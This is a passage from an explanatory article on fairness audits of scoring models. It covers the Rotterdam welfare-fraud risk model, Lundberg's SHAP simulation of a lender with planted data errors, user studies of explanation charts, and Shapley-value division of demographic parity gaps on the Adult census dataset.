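- the average of f(woman, C) − f(man, C) among women, which is the effect of the recorded sex
- the average of f(man, C) among women minus its average among men, which is the effect of all the other ways in which the groups' records differ

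The second amount can have either sign, so a gap can be larger or smaller than the effect of the input itself.

### Sex, parenthood and language

Rotterdam's model produced examples of both.

| Characteristic | Comparison of real groups | One characteristic changed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
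| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

For women, the gap of 0.01 is roughly the 0.02 added by their recorded sex, minus 0.01 because their other inputs tended to lower their scores. The split is approximate because the test averaged the change over everyone, not just women. Lighthouse Reports suggests that women might have had better Dutch, but it did not establish which inputs lowered their scores. The difference matters more at the high-risk threshold than it appears to from the averages. When only sex was changed, women were over-represented among high-risk records by a factor of 1.13 and men were under-represented by a factor of 0.90, so a record was 1.25 times as likely to be high risk if the recorded sex was female.

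The team also repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones. Among these records, men were slightly more likely than women to be rated high risk, but changing a record from man to woman still raised the score. An auditor who saw only the group rates could have concluded that the model treated men worse. A woman would still have had grounds to complain that she scored higher than a man with the same record, regardless of how other women scored.

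About 17% of parents were in the top tenth of risk scores, and WIRED puts their rate at a little over twice that of people without children. Yet when every record was changed to show a parent of one child, only about 11% scored above the threshold. Most of the over-representation therefore came from inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Deleting the parenthood inputs would probably have removed little of the gap.

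The factor of 1.09 may underestimate how much the model used parenthood. It is for one child, whereas the 1.7 covers parents with any number of children. The test changed the parenthood marker and the number of children together, but the model also used the parent's age at the birth of the first child and whether there was a child in primary school. If these inputs stayed unchanged, the test missed part of what the model had learned about parents.

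This problem is clearer with language, because about 20 inputs recorded some aspect of it. They covered speaking, writing and understanding Dutch, and whether and when the person had passed the language requirement. If only one of these inputs is changed, the others still indicate whether the person's Dutch is good. Lighthouse Reports therefore also changed the inputs for Dutch proficiency together, giving everyone poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other. Poor Dutch made a high-risk score 2.22 times as likely, a larger effect than any single language input had.

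An auditor therefore has to decide which inputs belong together before running the test, which is partly a judgment about what the inputs stand for. Here they stood partly for origin, since people who also spoke a language other than Dutch were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of 1.4. But they matched origin only loosely, since Turkish speakers were under-represented. The spoken-language input coded 265 languages as numbers. About half of the people had the code 0, whose meaning the city could not explain, and they were over-represented too.

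### Combined profiles

Since the effect of one input depends on the others, the journalists also changed several at once. One profile, "Sara", is a single mother of two who has come out of a long relationship and can't pay her bills. Records with these characteristics were almost three times as likely to be rated high risk as records of men with the opposite ones. Another, "Yusef", is an Arabic-speaking migrant who shares a flat in a district where most residents have a migrant background. When Lighthouse Reports gave every record a profile like his, over 16% were rated high risk. A migrant mother, who combines both profiles, was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man.

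WIRED started with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man, who places 16,815 out of 30,000 in the city's ranking, where a higher number means a higher risk. Changing his profile step by step to match Sara's moves him to 28,717, and anyone above 27,000 may face investigation.

The number of places a person moves in the ranking is a misleading measure of which change matters most. The journalists did not have the real ranking, so they drew 30,000 scores from a normal distribution with the mean and spread that the city had supplied. Those scores crowd together near the middle, so a small rise there moves a person past many more people than the same rise near the top. Converting the places back into scores puts the changes in a different order.

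| Change to the record | Places gained | Rise in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 4,542 | 0.41 |
| No children to two children | 2,134 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 0.45 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 0.48 |

Changing the sex input produced the largest rise in the ranking, largely because it was changed first. Adding money problems produced the smallest rise in the ranking but the largest increase in the score. As with DUO's rule, even the score increases hold only for this order of changes.

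### Fifty-two young people

Age was the most important input in the city's own evaluation, almost three times as important as the next. Changing age alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, more than five times the effect of changing sex, with younger people scoring higher. People under 27 made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, but the training data contained only 52 of them, while a representative set would have contained about 880.

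A sample of 52 is too small to estimate how often young people break the rules. If investigators had found breaches in half of a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 880 people, the range would be about 47% to 53%. WIRED concludes that the model had inferred the riskiness of youth from a sample so small that it was "effectively useless". This criticism is sound for the scores of people in their early twenties, but it goes too far for the age effect as a whole. Scores fell with age across ten-year steps, and the model could have learned a general decline from the records of over 12,000 people aged 27 or older.

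How people came to be in the records is a more serious problem. The city investigated some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some because they belonged to a category it was checking that year, such as all men in one postcode area. Suppose investigators find breaches in 21% of people picked at random and 60% of people reported in tips. If the men in the records came mostly from random checks and the women mostly from tips, a model would learn that women are much riskier, even if both sexes break the rules equally often. Rotterdam declined to give details of how it had selected people, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened to the young, women or any other group.

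As in Amsterdam, the training records also included too many people who had broken a rule, about half compared with 21% in the random checks. Lighthouse Reports calculated its threshold from these records, so it was higher than the one for ordinary recipients. When every record was changed to describe a migrant mother, about 26% passed this threshold, but nearly 50% passed an estimate of the lower threshold used in practice. The direction of the gaps was similar at other thresholds.

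### What changing an input cannot reveal

Changing one input for everyone creates some records of people who could hardly exist. For example, making everyone the parent of a young child also gives young children to people in their late sixties. The model has learned nothing about people like that, so its scores for them are arbitrary, yet they are included in the average with the meaningful ones. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 rules that tie inputs together, such as that a parent must have at least one child, and changed those inputs jointly. This removes contradictory records but leaves improbable ones. Repeating the test on artificial records guards against the possibility that the results might hold only for the model's training data, but the same changes still produce the same odd combinations.

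Changing only the parenthood inputs also leaves out effects that run through other inputs. A mother may have worked fewer years, had more appointments with the city and gone into debt because she has children. The model uses all of this information, but the copy of her record without children keeps the same employment history, appointments and debts. The factor of 1.09 therefore measures how the model uses the parenthood inputs, while the 1.7 is closer to what parents experienced. Neither is the causal effect of having children, which would require knowing what the rest of the record would have looked like if she had none.

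An average change in score can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In a model like this, being recorded as a man may raise the score for some people and lower it for others, so an average change of zero could mean that the input has no effect or that its effects cancel. The test produces two scores for each person, so an auditor can look at the individual changes before averaging them.

Without the labels, Lighthouse Reports could not use either test to determine whether the model was wrong more often about one group. It could not calculate false positive or false discovery rates, as it later did in Amsterdam, or check whether women and men with the same score broke the rules equally often. The results show gaps between groups that the model produced using sex, age and language, but they do not show bias measured against the true number of breaches.

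Error rates alone would not settle whether the city was allowed to use these inputs. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that selecting people as high risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. Evidence that an input raises the score is relevant to that kind of objection even without error rates. WIRED adds that the law gives welfare fraud investigators unusual freedom to use sensitive characteristics, and that Dutch courts were still examining the matter in 2023.

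### Rotterdam's response and later analyses

Rotterdam accepted the main findings and told the journalists that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city's code included a check for whether people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. Officials ran similar checks but never this one. They changed the selection of inputs four times and still could not remove the gaps. Yet in 2021 the city councillor Richard Moti maintained that there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the algorithm.

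The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned in its April 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the safeguards were insufficient. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations and stopped using the model later that year, or by February 2022 according to the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*. It then tried to develop a better version but gave up because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would introduce discrimination by origin. It now regards the Dutch language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but notes that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

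The Algorithm Register also states that the model did not process age or health, but the model file includes both. Age was the model's strongest input, and other inputs counted the days on which a person had physical or psychological problems.

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a committee convened by Algorithm Audit judged 17 of the inputs one at a time. It rejected sex, number of children, postcode, low literacy and caseworkers' ratings of assertiveness. It accepted missed appointments, living arrangements and age, even though age moved the scores more than any other input, so a large effect was not enough to rule an input out. The committee also thought low literacy could be a good reason to contact someone to help with the paperwork. It objected to the model as a whole because the city could explain a selection only through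 statistics about hundreds of trees, which made it practically impossible for a citizen to contest the selection.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have foreseen the bias without running the model, by comparing its list of inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy and its suspicion of single and migrant mothers. Officials could have done this years earlier and with little effort. The comparison would have flagged the inputs on language, children and past partners as suspect, but it could not have shown how they affected the scores. Being single, for example, had little effect, while the length of the last relationship had a considerable effect.

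Others have also used the artificial records to test remedies. For *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Versluis (2025) trained similar models and compared their scores for 13 of the journalists' profiles. Reweighting the records narrowed the gaps, as did adversarial training, which penalises a model when a second model can guess people's group from their scores. Small changes in the inputs or weights could alter the gaps substantially. Because the city still holds the real labels, Versluis could not test whether the models with smaller gaps were better at finding people who had broken the rules.

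## A simulated lender with planted errors

Lighthouse Reports showed that Rotterdam's model used sex, age and language, but without the labels it could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about one group. Whoever writes a simulation knows the truth about every person in it, so they can plant an error in one feature or in the labels and check whether a tracing method finds it. Lundberg ran such a test on an invented lender in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for SHAP. SHAP is a popular program that explains predictions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

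### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Marginal worth is how much the winnings rise when that player joins. It depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible order of joining.

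For a learned model, the players are the input features and the winnings are the prediction for one person. A feature "joins" when the calculation starts to use that person's own value for it. Until then, the calculation fills in values from a sample of other people and averages the resulting predictions. Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the features in the set S have the person's own values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

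φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. The last bracket is what feature j adds when it joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

An invented lender gives applicants 2 points of risk for a short job history, 1 point for a late payment, and 4 extra points for having both. Half of all applicants have a short job history, half have a late payment, and the two are independent. The average score is therefore 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5. An applicant with both problems scores 7, which leaves 4.5 points above the average to divide between the two features.

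- If job history joins first, the average rises from 2.5 to 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5. Job history adds 2 points, and late payment then adds the remaining 2.5.
- If late payment joins first, the average rises from 2.5 to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Late payment adds 1.5 points, and job history then adds 3.

Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 points to job history and 2 to late payment, for a total of 4.5. Shapley values always add up to the person's prediction minus the average prediction. A feature that never changes the output gets zero, and two features that always add the same amount get equal values. If a model is the sum of two scores, a feature's value is the sum of its values in each. Only Shapley values have all four properties, so game theorists often call them a fair division. "Fair" here describes how the points are divided among features and doesn't indicate whether the model treats people fairly.

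### From one prediction to a gap between groups

To trace a gap, Lundberg calculates the Shapley values for every applicant, averages each feature's values among women and among men, and subtracts:

gap in average output = Σ (mean of φⱼ among women − mean of φⱼ among men), added over all features j.

The parts add up to the whole gap because each person's values sum to that person's output minus the same overall average, which cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the invented lender has 100 female and 100 male applicants:

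| Record | Score | Value for job history | Value for late payment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 40 | 10 |
| Short job history only | 2 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 20 | 30 |
| Late payment only | 1 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 20 | 30 |

Women score 3.4 on average and men 1.6, a gap of 1.8 points. The value for job history averages 0.5 among women and −0.5 among men, so job history accounts for 1.0 point of the gap. The value for late payment averages 0.4 among women and −0.4 among men, so late payment accounts for the other 0.8.

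The split accounts for the whole gap but doesn't show how the gap arises. Two-thirds of it, 4 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 1.2 points, comes from the extra charge for having both problems, which 40 women and only 10 men pay. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature, so a chart with one bar per feature would not show that the lender could remove most of the gap by dropping the extra charge.

### Seven versions of the lender

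Lundberg's simulation has 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Each applicant has four hidden qualities: income stability, income amount, spending restraint, and consistency. The program draws each quality at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies the four together. The 40% of applicants with the lowest products default on their loans. Sex plays no part in this, so any gap between women and men in the model's predictions must come from an error or from chance.

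The lender sees only four features, which reflect these qualities imperfectly: job history, reported income, recent credit inquiries and late payments. Its model adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees to predict default as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of repayment. A 50% risk has log-odds of 0, a 40% risk −0.41 and a 30% risk −0.85.

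Lundberg's model has 500 trees, as Rotterdam's did, but each of its trees makes only one split. The effect of one feature on the log-odds therefore never depends on another, and each feature gets the same share of the credit whatever order the features are added in. The simulation tests whether the comparison between groups finds planted errors, but not how well Shapley values handle interactions like the extra charge above.

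| Scenario | Planted error | Women's predicted risk compared with men's | Feature that gets the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | About equal | None |
| B | Women's reported income is too low, by 15,000 on average | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's records omit up to two late payments each | Lower | Late payments |
| D | The labels omit a quarter of women's defaults | About equal | None |
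| E | As in D, and the model also receives a purchase score that correlates with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
| F | As in E, and women's recorded job histories are too short | About equal | Purchase score (lowers risk) and job history (raises it) |
| G | As in F, and the model also receives sex as an input | Lower | Sex (lowers risk) and job history (raises it) |

In scenarios B and C, the method assigns the gap to the feature with the error and gets its direction right. Lundberg adds that the breakdown can detect an error more reliably than the total gap. The total includes chance differences in all four features, while each bar includes only the chance differences in one feature.

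The labels in scenario D show a default rate of 30% for women and 40% for men, although the true rate is 40% for both. The model can't reproduce this difference because none of its features indicates who is a woman. It learns roughly the combined rate of 35%, so it underestimates the true risk for both women and men. Comparing the predictions for women and men would not reveal this bias because it affects both groups about equally.

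Scenario E keeps the faulty labels and adds a score for purchases from a "brand X". The score is one point higher for women on average, with enough random variation that guesses of an applicant's sex based on it would be right about 73% of the time. The score is unrelated to loan repayment, but the model uses it because people with high scores have fewer recorded defaults. As a result, women's predicted risk falls below men's.

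The method assigns this gap to the purchase score, even though the score contains no error and an auditor who checked how the shop recorded its sales would find nothing wrong. The bar correctly shows which feature carries the gap into the predictions, but the mistake is in the labels, as it was in the American health-care score.

### Errors that cancel out

In scenario F, the missing defaults lower women's predicted risk and the shortened job histories raise it. The two effects roughly cancel, so the average predictions show no measurable gap, but the breakdown shows two large bars pointing in opposite directions.

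The errors cancel on average, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity would pass this lender. But a woman who doesn't shop at brand X is penalised for her shortened job history and gets no benefit from the purchase score, so her credit rating is worse than it should be.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers such cancellation a general weakness of audits that look only at outcomes. His remedy is an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second model that predicts each person's group from the Shapley values of the first model's prediction for that person. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first treats the groups differently.

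The inspector should catch scenario F, where women's Shapley values differ from men's for two features, but it would miss scenario D, where the values are alike. It would also flag some models that make no mistakes. If women at a clinic do have thinner bones, an accurate model will have different Shapley values for women and men. The test is good at finding hidden gaps, but someone still has to decide whether each gap is justified.

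### Separating label errors from feature errors

A bar for the purchase score could mean that either the score or the labels are wrong. To tell which, Lundberg gives the model the applicant's sex as an extra input in scenario G. The purchase score was useful only as a rough indicator of sex, so the model stops using it once sex is an input. Job history still carries information about how stable a person's income is, so the model keeps using it.

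The whole bar for the purchase score moves to sex, and the bar for job history stays where it was. Lundberg concludes that label errors caused the part that moved and an error in a feature caused the part that stayed. This version has a larger gap than scenario F, and he proposes it only for diagnosis. A US lender could not use it for real decisions because the law forbids considering sex.

However, the size of the bar for sex does not measure the label error, because the model can also use sex to correct for other features. If sex were added to scenario B, where the labels are correct but women's reported income is too low, the model would have to lower women's risk to make up for the missing income and match the labels, so a bar for sex would appear. In scenario G, the bar for sex probably reflects both the label error and a similar correction for job history.

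A real difference in default rates would produce the same pattern as missing defaults. If women repaid more reliably for reasons that the features did not capture, the purchase score would reflect this, and the disparity attributed to it would shift to sex once the model received sex as an input. Lundberg can rule this out only because he wrote the simulation. A bank would need independent evidence of who had defaulted.

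### Real differences and approval rates

A bar for reported income looks the same whether the records understate women's income or women really earn less, and Lundberg says the method cannot distinguish the two. His code includes a setting that gives women lower true incomes, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

The two explanations require different remedies. If the records are wrong, correcting them makes the model more accurate and narrows the gap. If women do earn less, there is no error to correct, and the lender has to decide to what extent a lower income justifies a higher risk score.

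Lundberg used the method to explain a gap in log-odds, but most applicants care about whether they get a loan. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a 5% risk to about 12.5% and a 50% risk to about 73%, and either change affects the decision only if the risk crosses the lender's cutoff.

As with DUO's score, two groups can have the same average while their members cross the cutoff at different rates, so the bars do not add up to the gap in approval rates. Other researchers avoid this mismatch by applying the Shapley value directly to a fairness criterion.

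### What people notice in an explanation

Lundberg wrote the simulation and knew what to look for, unlike loan officers and members of the public. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested what people make of such charts. They showed a loan model's recommendations to 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. In ten of the eleven surveys the model favoured men, and in the other it approved women and men at about the same rate. Each participant saw seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The biased model recommended a loan for only one of them. The researchers compared several ways of explaining the model, two of them based on Shapley values.

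Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for most of this relation, because people who understood the explanation saw more bias and therefore trusted the model less.

The type of chart made a large difference to comprehension. Participants averaged 39.7 on a test with a chart that stacks up Shapley values, and 23.9 with charts that show how the prediction changes as one input changes. The second kind of chart applies to one applicant the method that the journalists applied to thousands of people in Rotterdam. The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values because the test asked which feature mattered most, which the other charts show only indirectly. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that different questions might have suited those charts better.

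In another experiment, the researchers kept the model the same and changed only the chart. A more complicated chart made participants see slightly less bias and trust the model slightly more, with almost no change in how well they understood it. A lender that chooses its own charts could therefore make a biased model look fairer. Participants also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan.

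### Whether decisions become fairer

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to decide on loans themselves, which Kaufman and colleagues did not do. The researchers deliberately biased a model against women, showed its predictions to 350 people, and asked them who would repay on time. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

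Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was a proxy for gender because several of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants in each group also saw a bar for every feature, showing how far that feature pushed the prediction towards repaying on time or paying late. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted too few women. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned which ones were women's colleges. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

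| Change | Rating of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale | Share of women accepted | Women's acceptance rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, with gender shown | Down 0.89 | Down 13 points | Down 0.13 |
| Adding explanations, with university shown | No clear change | Down 7 points | Down 0.10 |
| Then disclosing the bias and the women's colleges | Down 0.66 | Up 10 points | Up 0.16 |

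Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart contained a bar for gender, but not when the same bias worked through universities. In both cases the explanations made people's decisions less fair, and participants' comments suggest why. Some who saw explanations wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", treating the model's bias as a fact about the school. One participant thought that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

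Explanations also appeared to make decisions more accurate, by 4 percentage points when gender was shown and 2 when university was shown. But the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the outcomes as well as the model, so decisions that agreed with the biased model were more often scored as correct.

Disclosing both the bias and the women's colleges made decisions fairer among people who had explanations, but not clearly fairer than those of people who had neither explanations nor disclosures. The disclosure therefore mainly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Without explanations, the same disclosure made people see the model as less fair but did not clearly change their decisions. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, in which explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair even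 after they could no longer see the model's advice.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a chart much closer to Lundberg's. This newer experiment used parole decisions instead of loans, and its chart shows how much each feature contributes to the AI's bias against an ethnic group rather than to one person's prediction. Forty-eight people decided cases alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart. They correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

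The researchers calculated the gap between each participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates, regardless of which group fared worse. The gap averaged 27.1 percentage points when people worked alone, 18.8 with advice and 14.4 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

But participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance alone produces larger differences when there are fewer cases. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would show average differences of 27.3, 19.6 and 14.0 points. These are almost exactly the reported results, so the improvement in this measure could be due entirely to the larger number of cases. The researchers say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss figures. They also generated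 the advice and the charts artificially, so the charts could not help anyone spot a real model's mistakes.

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany oversaw AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Advice from the fair AI reduced gender bias in their hiring and lending decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

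## A census-income model and the division of its gap among correlated features

In Lundberg's simulated lender, each feature reflected a different hidden quality of the applicant, so the features had little information in common. Features in real records overlap. Marital status, age and working hours all carry some information about a person's sex, and a model can make the same predictions from different combinations of them. An analyst dividing a gap among such features has to decide which of them gets credit for the information they share. Much of the research on this problem uses one set of American census records from the 1990s.

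### The Adult dataset

The Adult dataset, also known as Census Income, contains 48,842 records from 1994 US census data. Each record lists 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours, race and sex. The task is to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a quarter of the people in the dataset did.

The records are public, real and small enough to process on a laptop, which helps explain why fairness researchers still use them, but they have serious limits as a benchmark. After inflation, $50,000 in 1994 is worth well over $100,000 today, so the label picks out high earners, and the gap would change with a different cutoff. The data include 32,650 men and 16,192 women. No real decision depends on guessing a person's income from a census form, so researchers treat a prediction of "over $50,000" as the favourable outcome, like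 being approved for a loan.

The recorded incomes already contain a large gap between men and women. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) set aside 30% of the records for testing, including those of 2,862 high-earning men and 501 high-earning women. If the test records had the same proportion of men and women as the full data, about 29% of the men and 10% of the women were high earners, a gap of 19 percentage points. A model that predicts recorded incomes accurately will reproduce most of this gap.

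### Making the contributions add up to the gap

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, apply the Shapley value to the demographic parity gap itself. They start by weighting each person's prediction:

- for a man, f(x) / p(men)
- for a woman, −f(x) / p(women)

Here f(x) is the predicted probability that the person earns over $50,000, and p is the group's share of the records. In Adult, about two-thirds of the people are men, so a man's weight is 1.5 and a woman's is −3. The average weighted prediction over everyone is then

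⅔ × 1.5 × (men's average) − ⅓ × 3 × (women's average) = men's average − women's average,

which is the gap.

The rest is the usual Shapley calculation, in which the value of a set of features S is

v(S) = weight × average of f(the person's own values for S, other people's values for the rest).

The weight always reflects the person's actual sex, even when the calculation gives the model someone else's. Before any feature has joined, v is the overall average prediction times the weight, and the weights average ⅔ × 1.5 − ⅓ × 3 = 0. Averaged over people, v therefore starts at zero and ends at the gap, so the features' contributions must add up to the gap.

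Since each person's weight is constant, a feature's contribution equals its average Shapley value among men minus its average among women. This is the subtraction Lundberg used, applied to probabilities instead of log-odds. Writing it with weights lets an analyst change them to suit another fairness criterion.

For equalized odds, Begley and colleagues compute the weights and averages only among people with the same true outcome. Among high earners, the contributions add up to the gap in true positive rates. Among everyone else, applying the same steps to the probability of a correct "no" gives the gap in true negative rates. Equal opportunity needs only the calculation for high earners. A user who considers occupation a legitimate reason for different predictions can also compare men and women within each occupation.

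These totals describe average probabilities. They match the gap in actual decisions only if the program approves each person at random with the predicted probability. A lender with a fixed cutoff should replace f(x) with its decision, 0 or 1. The contributions then add up to the gap in approval rates, which Lundberg's division of log-odds could not explain.

### Retraining a model to stop using sex

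Begley and colleagues used Adult to test whether a model can hide a gap by no longer reading sex. They trained a small neural network on 12 features, and its demographic parity gap was 0.193. They then continued the training with an extra penalty in the loss:

3 × | f(x with sex set to male) − f(x with sex set to female) |.

This builds the input-changing test from Rotterdam into the training. The penalty falls to zero once changing the recorded sex no longer changes the output.

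The retrained network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for over 98% of the test records. Its gap was 0.184, barely smaller than before. The contribution of sex dropped to zero, while those of marital status and relationship grew. "Relationship" is the person's role in the household, such as "husband" or "wife", so it reveals the sex of most married people. The retraining removed the network's functional dependence on sex but left nearly all of the statistical dependence.

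This result counts against a shortcut proposed in the same year. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) suggests checking demographic parity by looking at the average size of the protected attribute's own Shapley value, and treating a value well above zero as a sign of a violation. The retrained network would pass this check despite a gap of more than 18 percentage points. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that the shortcut works for a linear model with mutually independent features, where no other feature can act as a proxy for the protected attribute.

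An invented example from Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, shows why proxies gain influence when a protected attribute disappears. A loan clerk sets interest rates by the rule

rate = base − salary − race,

where "race" is positive for White applicants and negative for others, so White applicants pay less. A model that receives salary, neighbourhood and race learns this rule exactly and ignores neighbourhood. Suppose neighbourhood has a correlation of r with race, salary has none with either, and all three have the same spread. Without the race column, the best-fitting model becomes

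rate = base − salary − r × neighbourhood.

With r = 0.6, neighbourhood now has a weight of 0.6. Because it only partly matches race, the racial gap shrinks to 0.6² = 36% of its former size, but applicants from poorer neighbourhoods pay more whatever their race. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend removing the influence of race while keeping every other feature's influence the same as when race was an input. In the example, this gives "base − salary", which has no racial gap.

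This kind of shifting can't change the total in Begley's method, which depends only on the predictions and on who is a man or a woman. A developer can redistribute the contributions by training the model to rely on other features, but can shrink their sum only by changing people's predictions. This protection is modest, since an auditor can get the same total without attribution by subtracting one sex's average prediction from the other's. A developer can still retrain the model until most of the gap is attributed to a feature that seems acceptable, such as education. More generally, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from a review of the field that explanations can be made to mislead an auditor.

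### Two columns with the same information

The Adult dataset records education twice, once as a category and once as a number. Begley and colleagues deleted the number before training. If they had kept both, how the gap was divided among the features would have depended on a technical choice that most charts of Shapley values omit.

In a simplified version, both columns contain a 1 for people with a degree and a 0 for everyone else. There are equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women have a degree. One model outputs the first column alone, and another outputs the average of the two columns. Both models give every graduate a 1 and everyone else a 0, so both have a gap of 0.2.

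The Shapley calculation has to fill in values for columns it has not yet added. Independent filling takes these values from a randomly chosen person. Conditional filling takes them only from people who match the person whose prediction is being explained on the columns already added.

For a graduate, both models start from the average output of 0.5 and end at 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide.

- With independent filling, the model that reads only the first column rises from 0.5 to 1 when that column joins, and doesn't move when the second joins. The first column gets 0.5 and the second gets nothing.
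- With independent filling, the model that averages both columns rises by 0.25 when either column joins. Each column gets 0.25.
- With conditional filling, a 1 in one column means that the missing value in the other must also be 1. Whichever column joins first takes the output to 1, under either model. Averaged over the two orders, each column gets 0.25.

Everyone without a degree gets the same amounts with a minus sign. Subtracting women's averages from men's divides the gap as follows:

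| Filling | Model | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Reads the first column only | 0.20 | 0 |
| Independent | Averages both columns | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Conditional | Reads the first column only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Conditional | Averages both columns | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Independent filling describes how the program works. If a clerk mistyped the second column, the model that reads only the first would give the same answers, so the second column's contribution is correctly zero. This matters in disputes over whether an organisation used a forbidden attribute. In Begley's retrained network, conditional filling would probably have given sex a share of the gap even though the output no longer depended on it, and a regulator might have taken the chart as proof of direct discrimination.

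Independent filling is weak because it tests the model on records that cannot exist, with a degree in one column and none in the other. The two models differ only on such records, so they fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces may depend on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start. A developer could therefore retrain the model and halve the first column's contribution without changing the prediction for any real person.

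Conditional filling avoids this because models that agree on all real people get the same division. It can also show that dropping a feature would not remove the gap. In *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) imagine a university that uses one of two identical course scores to admit students. If an analysis attributes the whole gap to that score, the admissions committee may drop it and retrain the model on the other score, which would produce the same gap.

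Conditional filling is harder to calculate. The analyst has to estimate how the missing features depend on the known ones for every combination of known features, and 12 features have 4,096 combinations. Errors in those estimates carry over into the attributions. Begley and colleagues call conditional filling "more natural" but present their method with independent filling because it is more common.

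An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an attribute should fill in values independently. Conditional filling better predicts what will happen if a column is removed, although retraining without the column and measuring the gap again is better still. Treating the two education columns as a single feature would settle the example, since that feature is assigned the whole 0.20 every time. The journalists in Rotterdam did something similar with the inputs on Dutch proficiency. It is harder to decide which features to group when they overlap only in part, as age and marital status do. None of these divisions explains why men and women differ on a feature, because explaining that requires assumptions about causes.

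### Interactions between features

The Shapley value splits the effect of a combination of features among the features in it, as it did with the invented lender's extra charge for having two problems. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) proposes fairness influence functions, which give each combination a separate share.

The division uses the variance of the model's predictions. If a model predicts yes for a share p of a group, the variance of its yes-or-no output in that group is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by 1 − p gives p. Established statistical methods can split the variance among single features and combinations of features. Dividing each part by 1 − p splits the group's yes rate in the same way, and subtracting one group's parts from the other's splits the gap between their yes rates.

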